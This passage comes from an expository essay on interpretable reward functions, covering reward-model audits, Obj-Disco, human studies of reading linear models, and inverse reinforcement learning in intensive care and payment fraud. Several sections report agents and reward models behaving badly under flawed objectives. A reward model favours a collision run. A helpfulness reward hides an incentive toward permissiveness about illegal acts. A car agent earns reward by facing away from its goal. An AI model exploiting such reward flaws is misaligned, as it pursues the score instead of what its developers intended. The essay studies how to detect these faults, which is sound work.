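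The predicted totals were still unreliable. Over 384 starting situations, choosing the movement with the highest predicted total replaced the existing recording 310 times, and 219 of those replacements were worse than the original. But the average true score rose from 0.444 to 0.460 because the gains were larger than the losses.

The researchers trained a second network to filter out movements that the reward model scores too highly. Its inputs include the five predicted qualities and the uncertainty of those predictions. They also required each replacement to have a minimum predicted advantage over the existing recording. The two filters left 111 replacements, 59 of which were worse than the recordings they replaced. In simulation, robots trained on the filtered set completed 76.3 per cent of their tasks, compared with 74.2 per cent when replacements were chosen by predicted total alone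 and 73.3 per cent with the original recordings.

The system was tested on videos of runs by a real robot arm. In one task, the arm had to push a block across a line. The reward model gave a run in which the arm hit an obstacle a higher score than a run without a collision. The second network rejected that run, and the system kept the collision-free one. Across 60 such choices, this check raised the number of selected runs that completed the task cleanly from 35 to 42. This is a practical benefit of predicting separate qualities, but it comes from one neural network checking another, and a person who reads the five qualities still doesn't learn why the total is high.

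### Tracing a score through the network

Another approach is to take apart the network that computes the score. A typical reward model processes an answer in layers. Each layer adds its output to a list of running totals, and the score is a weighted sum of the final totals. The score therefore exactly equals a constant plus the contributions from each part of each layer. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, tested whether the parts with large contributions are the ones that matter.

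He took a preferred answer and a rejected one, replaced one part of the network's output for one answer with its output for the other, and let the rest of the network run from there. The change in the score measures that part's causal effect. He repeated this for all 64 parts and compared the ranking by effect with the ranking by contribution. The average rank correlation was −0.256 for Skywork, a reward model with a single score, and −0.027 for ArmoRM. In one comparison about helpfulness, Skywork's three largest contributions came from its last three layers, while two of the three largest effects, including the largest, came from parts of its first layer.

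The contributions fail as an explanation because the parts are not separate. Changing an early layer changes the input to every later one, and other layers may compensate for a change to a late layer. In the house model, each term depends on its own measurement, so moving a house closer to the centre changes only the closeness term. This separation lets a reader treat a contribution as a cause, and writing a score as a sum isn't enough to create it.

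Nadaf's experiment was small, with one pair of answers per model for each of three dimensions, and the individual correlations ranged from −0.445 to 0.125. He compared layers of the network, not ArmoRM's 19 ratings, so the result doesn't show that those ratings are misleading. It does show that an exact breakdown of a score needs to be tested by intervention before anyone relies on it.

### Rebuilding an opaque reward as a weighted sum

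Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, start from what an opaque reward does to a model in training. Their method, Obj-Disco, uses copies of the model saved at intervals during training and builds a weighted sum that approximates the reward. Each term is a phrase in plain language, such as "increase response length and verbosity", and a language model scores answers on it from 0 to 1. The procedure adds one term at a time:

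1. Find the prompts where the current sum predicts the reward worst.
2. Show a language model how the answers to those prompts changed during training, and have it propose objectives that might explain the change.
3. Choose the proposal that most reduces the remaining error.
4. Keep it if several other language models, given only the phrase, produce similar scores, and if the average score follows a regular trend over training.

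To test the reconstructed sum, the researchers trained a fresh model on it and scored the model's answers with the original reward. The average score was consistently above 90 per cent of what a model trained on the original reward scored. This is encouraging, but the percentage, like the competitive ratios of the heart policies, depends on where the scale's zero lies. If a model scores 8 before training, 10 after training on the original reward and 9 after training on the reconstruction, the ratio is 90 per cent even though the reconstruction achieved only half of the gain.

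People could also see some resemblance between the models' answers. In one study, participants saw an answer from the model trained on the original reward and chose the most similar of four others. They picked the answer from Obj-Disco's model 35.6 per cent of the time and the untrained model's answer 20.6 per cent of the time. In another study, participants saw example answers from successive stages of training and chose which of four objectives they illustrated. They were right 39.9 per cent of the time with Obj-Disco's examples, compared with 25.5 per cent for random examples, which is no better than guessing.

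The strongest argument for the method is that it can find a fault nobody had listed. The researchers applied it to a public reward model meant to measure helpfulness. One of the reconstructed sums had a weight of 0.35 on specific practical advice, 0.27 on length, and 0.08 on being more permissive about illegal or unethical acts. A reviewer who looked only at the largest weights would have missed the term for permissiveness. A rubric, or a constitution turned into criteria, can reveal only the faults its writers thought to include. In this case, a fixed list of 15 objectives exposed a harmful incentive less often than the open search did.

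But Obj-Disco often missed harmful objectives. It found one in 58.8 per cent of 34 separate runs, compared with 44.1 per cent for the list of 15 and none for a language model that proposed all the objectives at once. If the runs are independent, at least one of three would find a harmful objective about 93 per cent of the time, so an auditor should repeat the search rather than trust a single clean result. Repeating it won't help with a fault that the language models can't detect, because they propose the objectives and also score them.

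Editing a reconstruction also does not change the reward it describes. If a reviewer reduces the weight on permissiveness from 0.08 to zero, the system still optimises the original reward, whereas the same edit to an ordinary weighted sum would change the objective. Developers can make the edit take effect by training on the reconstructed sum instead of the original reward, but the objective is then a fixed sum, and they lose whatever the opaque score captured that the sum does not. Before deciding, they should have experts judge which score is right on the answers where the two disagree most.

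## Experiments on whether people find the faults in readable models

The case for readable objectives depends on people being able to find the faults in the ones they read. This takes four separate abilities: predicting the score an option will get, spotting a term with the wrong direction or shape, spotting a wrong weight, and noticing that a term is missing. Controlled experiments have mostly tested prediction. One series comes close to testing whether people notice a missing term, and its results are discouraging. The evidence on wrong terms comes from researchers reading their own models, as when Gaebler and colleagues found the sycophancy weight. The evidence on wrong weights comes from people who stated weights rather than reviewing them.

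### Predicting what a model will say

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants used a linear model, which is a weighted sum of unbounded terms, to help them estimate apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, who all saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. The researchers varied only how they presented the model. Some participants saw a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used all eight facts. Half of each group saw the model's coefficients, and half saw only its predictions. A fifth group had no model. The researchers built the two models so that their rounded predictions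 agreed on all but one of the test apartments, so differences in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

Participants first practised on ten apartments and learned the real prices. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate.

People who saw the two-fact model's coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions. They had little to remember, since the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. But people who saw all eight coefficients did worse than everyone else, including people who saw none. The coefficient for the total number of rooms was negative because that number overlaps with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers suspect that some participants thought the negative sign was a mistake.

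Understanding the short model didn't help people use it. On ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than other participants followed the opaque model with eight facts. They would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions.

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar effect of length. In the study, 1,000 people worked out the output of models that researchers usually consider readable, and then how the output would change if an input changed. Their accuracy fell as the number of arithmetic operations rose. Once someone has read the scores off the curves, a weighted sum of n terms takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions, which is 5 operations for the three-term house model and 177 for the 89 criteria from Anthropic's constitution.

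In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), Sanneman and Shah argue that someone who sees where a robot has misunderstood a task can teach it more efficiently. They compared many kinds of explanation in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). When a reward had more features, participants understood it less well and found it more work. Showing people the reward itself was effective at every level of complexity, but complete or nearly complete information also increased the workload. Among the other explanations, simplified summaries of the reward worked best, and they also reduced the workload when the reward was complex.

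These results support showing experts a summary first, such as the combined weight of each of the constitution's eight families of criteria, while keeping the full list available. But they concern how well people understand a reward, and someone can fully understand a reward without noticing that it is wrong.

### An apartment with three bathrooms

The apartment experiments also tested what people do when a model makes a large mistake. The last two apartments in the first experiment each had one bedroom. One had two bathrooms, and the other, which the researchers invented, had three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models overpriced these apartments because neither took into account how many bedrooms the bathrooms served. In the two-fact model, the invented apartment's two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its price, as much as another 700 square feet would have.

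The value of a bathroom depends on the number of bedrooms, which violates what decision analysts call preferential independence. A bounded curve that levelled off at two bathrooms would have halved the excess but also undervalued large apartments with three bathrooms.

Participants who could see the model's coefficients corrected its price for the three-bathroom apartment less than those who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then varied the experiment to find out why.

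| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Did seeing the coefficients make people worse at correcting the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes, for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to resemble the rest of the country | Yes, for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Half of the people saw a warning about the unusual layout | Yes without the warning, no with it |

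The researchers' main explanation is information overload. People who were busy with coefficients overlooked the odd layout, and a line of text pointing out the layout removed the difference. A second explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people had just guessed the model's prediction. Those who knew the coefficients guessed high, in line with its actual prediction. The others wrongly assumed that the model would account for the odd layout, so they guessed lower and stayed closer to that lower figure. The disadvantage of seeing the coefficients remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

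It is unclear how far this counts against audits. The participants were members of the public who used one model in one field, and the researchers say that domain experts might behave differently. The participants were also asked only to price an apartment, not to look for a fault in the model. The 2021 version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* notes that someone who corrects a bad price doesn't necessarily understand why the model got it wrong.

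The researchers had found the fault by reading the model. They saw that the coefficient for bathrooms was large, looked for cases where it would overprice an apartment, and designed the test apartments accordingly. They write that this would have been harder with an opaque model. Participants had the same coefficient on the screen but were doing a different task, and they overlooked the problem.

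An audit can borrow from both. Experts could score a set of options before they see the objective, as in the third experiment, so that its totals don't influence them. The organisers could also mark options with unusual combinations of levels, and ask the experts to invent an option that each term would score too highly. The researchers suggest the first two measures for decision aids, along with hiding a model's internals until someone asks for them, but had not yet tested these recommendations in practice.

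### Approving a weight

A weight expresses the value of a swing, so it should rise when the range gets wider. In von Nitzsch and Weber's experiments of 1993, people adjusted their weights too little when the range changed. The house example shows how much this can matter. When the designers extended the size range from 700 to 900 square feet, the buyer's weight on size should have doubled from 0.50 to 1.00. Suppose that she raises it only halfway, to 0.75. Before normalisation, the totals are

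House 2: 0.50 + 0.85·0.70 + 0.75·0.33 = 1.34
House 3: 0.95 + 0.85·0 + 0.75·0.50 = 1.33

and House 2 wins, although House 3 won under the original range. To preserve the ranking, she would have to raise the weight to more than 0.87, which is about three quarters of the full adjustment.

The experiments tested people who state weights, but there is little reason to expect people who approve weights to do better. An expert who accepted a weight of 0.50 under the old range may well accept it again under the new one, because the number and the name of the term are the same. But 200 extra square feet would now make up for a quarter of the swing in cost instead of half. The expert's signature is much better evidence if the form states the trade-off in ordinary units, for example that 200 square feet are worth as much as a price cut from £220,000 to £180,000.

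Designers could measure the problem by giving two groups of experts the same weights with different ranges. If both groups approve equally often, the experts are probably responding to the names of the terms rather than to the trade-offs.

A weight in a reward may be there to help the learning algorithm rather than to express what its author wants. *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment* (Booth, 2024) found that experts write rewards for reinforcement learning with the learning algorithm in mind. An engineer might, for instance, put a large weight on an early step of a task only because the robot otherwise never gets that far. A reviewer who asked whether the step was worth that much would object to a weight that works as intended. People who write rewards should therefore record which weights express a preference and which help the algorithm.

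### Curves learned from doctors' decisions

Experts who can't state weights reliably may still act on good ones. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from people's actions by looking for one under which those actions make sense. *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (Chang, Adam and colleagues, 2021) applied it to 9,404 intensive care stays by patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Every two hours, doctors could give fluids, drugs that raise blood pressure, both or neither, and the researchers sorted each treatment into four levels.

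The reward is a sum of curves, one for each of 29 measurements:

r = f₁(y₁) + f₂(y₂) + … + f₂₉(y₂₉)

where the y's are the patient's measurements after the treatment. The researchers used future values because doctors choose a treatment for what it will do. They learned the curves as follows:

1. Train a model to predict a patient's next measurements under each possible treatment. Sicker patients get stronger treatment, so the researchers reweighted the records to keep the model from blaming the treatment for the sickness.
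2. Train a computer policy that chooses treatments to earn a high reward under the current curves.
3. Adjust the curves so that they score the results of the doctors' choices above the results of the policy's choices.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the two sets of results are hard to distinguish.

For comparison, the team fitted a second version in which every curve had to be a straight line. The two versions matched the doctors' choices equally often, 74.7 per cent of the time with curves and 74.8 per cent with straight lines. But they gave very different accounts of what the doctors were trying to achieve:

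| Measurement | Normal range used for checking | Learned curve | Learned straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average arterial pressure | 70 to 100 | Rises above 65, falls after 100 | Rises slightly |
| Systolic blood pressure | 90 to 180 | Low for low pressure, but still high at 200 | Lower is better |
| Lactate | 0 to 2 | Drops sharply beyond 2 | Higher is better |
| Temperature (°C) | 36 to 38 | Highest in the normal range | Hotter is better |
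| Oxygen pressure in the blood | 75 to 100 | Drops just above 100, but high below 80 | Higher is better |
| Heart rate | 40 to 100 | Slower is better, even at 20 | Slower is better |

The straight lines reward lower systolic pressure in patients whose problem is low blood pressure, and they also reward deeper unconsciousness. A doctor would immediately reject such terms, but the problem doesn't show in the accuracy figures. Chang and colleagues think that when a straight line can't fit one measurement, the model compensates by reversing the signs of the terms for related measurements.

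A learner can get signs wrong even when straight lines are the right form. The team also simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using a known true reward. In one version, every term in the true reward was a straight line, yet the learner that used straight lines still learned the wrong sign for glucose. Its policy earned 0.343, compared with 0.345 for the ideal policy, so good performance is weak evidence that the terms are right.

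The researchers checked the curves themselves, comparing them with normal ranges taken mostly from health websites, such as the Mayo Clinic's, and comparing two of them with a reward that clinicians had designed for an earlier study. They report no review by the doctors whose goals the curves are supposed to describe. Their standards were somewhat uneven. They count the straight lines' departures from medical knowledge as failures of the linear form, but call two of the curves' departures, the high rewards for a systolic pressure of 200 and for low oxygen, artefacts of the fitting method.

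Normal ranges also can't show whether a curve describes doctors' goals correctly. If a curve departs from the guidelines, the learner may have made a mistake, or the doctors may have aimed for something else, perhaps for good reasons. Someone would have to ask the doctors to find out. A comparison with normal ranges tests only the shapes of the curves. It doesn't test the weights, which set how much a rise in lactate counts relative to a fall in blood pressure.

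### Why the plots needed a choice of scale

Because of scale invariance, the data don't determine how tall the curves should be, so Chang and colleagues had to choose a scale to draw the curves and the straight lines on the same axes. They multiplied all of one model's curves by the same factor, a, chosen to bring their lowest and highest points as close as possible to those of the other model.

Suppose that all curves start at zero, that the additive model's curves for two measurements each rise by 1, and that the straight lines rise by 2 and 4. The factor that minimises

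|1 − 2a| + |1 − 4a|

is a quarter, so on the plot the lines rise by 0.5 and 1. It looks as if the linear model gives the first measurement half the importance that the additive model gives it. With a factor of one half, the lines would rise by 1 and 2, and it would look as if the linear model gave the second measurement twice the importance. Only the ratio of 1 to 2 within the linear model is a fact about that model.

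Bounded terms with normalised weights would make the choice unnecessary. Designers can rescale each curve to run from 0 to 1, use its original height as its weight and divide the weights by their sum. In the example, the weights would be 0.50 and 0.50 for the additive model and 0.33 and 0.67 for the linear one. The heights still depend on where each input range ends, so designers would have to cut off regions with too little data before rescaling.

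### A tree that rewarded facing away from the goal

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learn a reward that people can read as a list of situations. A tree of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a car is within a certain distance of its goal, sorts every time step into one situation, and each situation has a fixed reward. A run's score is the sum of each situation's reward multiplied by the number of time steps spent in it. Like the trees in *DT-PBO*, this tree can represent interactions between quantities.

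The researchers collected preferences between recorded runs from 62 people and trained agents on the resulting trees in four simulated tasks. Agents did well at landing a spacecraft and balancing a pole. In a task where a car had to drive to a goal, some runs succeeded, while in others the car made no attempt to reach it. Bewley and Lecue then read the tree:

| Situation | Reward per time step |
|---|---|
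| Within 1.16 of the goal | 0.613 |
| Between 1.16 and 5.84 from the goal | 0.047 |
| Farther away, and well to either side of the starting line | −0.565 or −0.458 |
| Farther away, near the starting line, facing away from the goal | 0.254 or 0.149 |
| Farther away, near the starting line, facing any other way | −0.410 or −0.050 |

The fourth row rewards a car for facing away from its goal. In one run of 200 steps, the car only faced away and earned 200·0.254, or about 51 points. In another, it drove to the goal and earned about 63. Since a car loses points when it first approaches the goal, one that starts by facing the goal has to spend about 92 of the 200 steps close to it to earn more than a car that never approaches it.

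The fault came from the recordings. Every car started facing right and reached the goal most easily when the goal was also on the right, so successful cars seldom left a narrow corridor. The learner wrongly treated staying in the corridor as part of what people liked. Bewley and Lecue attribute the reward for facing away to a similar error.

The tree made this diagnosis possible, but the researchers read it after they saw the car misbehave. We don't know whether the 62 participants, or anyone else, would have objected to the tree before training. The fourth row looks wrong enough that many people might have. A reader could also have noticed how uncertain that row's reward was, because the tree lists it as 0.254 with a standard deviation of 0.494.

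A missing condition is harder to see. In another experiment, one person gave feedback while an agent was learning to land the spacecraft. The first tree rewarded being close to the ground, which sounds reasonable for a landing, but the agent crashed because its speed didn't affect the reward. In a second run, the researchers spread the same amount of feedback over more of the training, so the person could react to later behaviour. The new tree penalised fast descents, which the first had not.

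### Payment fraud, and a rule checked on data

In *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) learn a reward that describes what fraudsters seem to prefer, based on their payment attempts at Ant International, a payment company. They use the reward to generate artificial fraud for training detectors and to help analysts understand real cases.

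The reward is a weighted sum, but some of its terms are products, as in OpenAI's rules for refusals. One such term equals 1 only if the system has just rejected a payment as risky and the person then switches to another card on the same device. The researchers also limit each weight to a fixed range. Limiting the weights does not bound the terms, because an unbounded feature can make a large contribution even with a small weight.

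To find revealing moments, the researchers compared the reward of each real payment with the average reward of 64 alternatives the person could have chosen. In one case, a run of high scores pointed to someone who had quickly tried several cards for the same amount, then tried a lower amount. The researchers turned this pattern into an exact rule and applied it to other payment histories. It matched 35 of 885 histories that ended in fraud (3.95 per cent) and 4 of 1,604 that ended in a legitimate payment (0.25 per cent). Requiring a larger or smaller drop in the amount gave similar results.

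Through the reward, the researchers found a pattern that is more common in fraud, though it covers only a small share of cases. Analysts now see such clues in their software. In the company's 30-day online test, the retrained detectors caught 393 additional fraudulent payments, but the test did not measure whether the clues helped analysts work faster or more accurately. A trial could measure this by showing the clues to a random half of the analysts.
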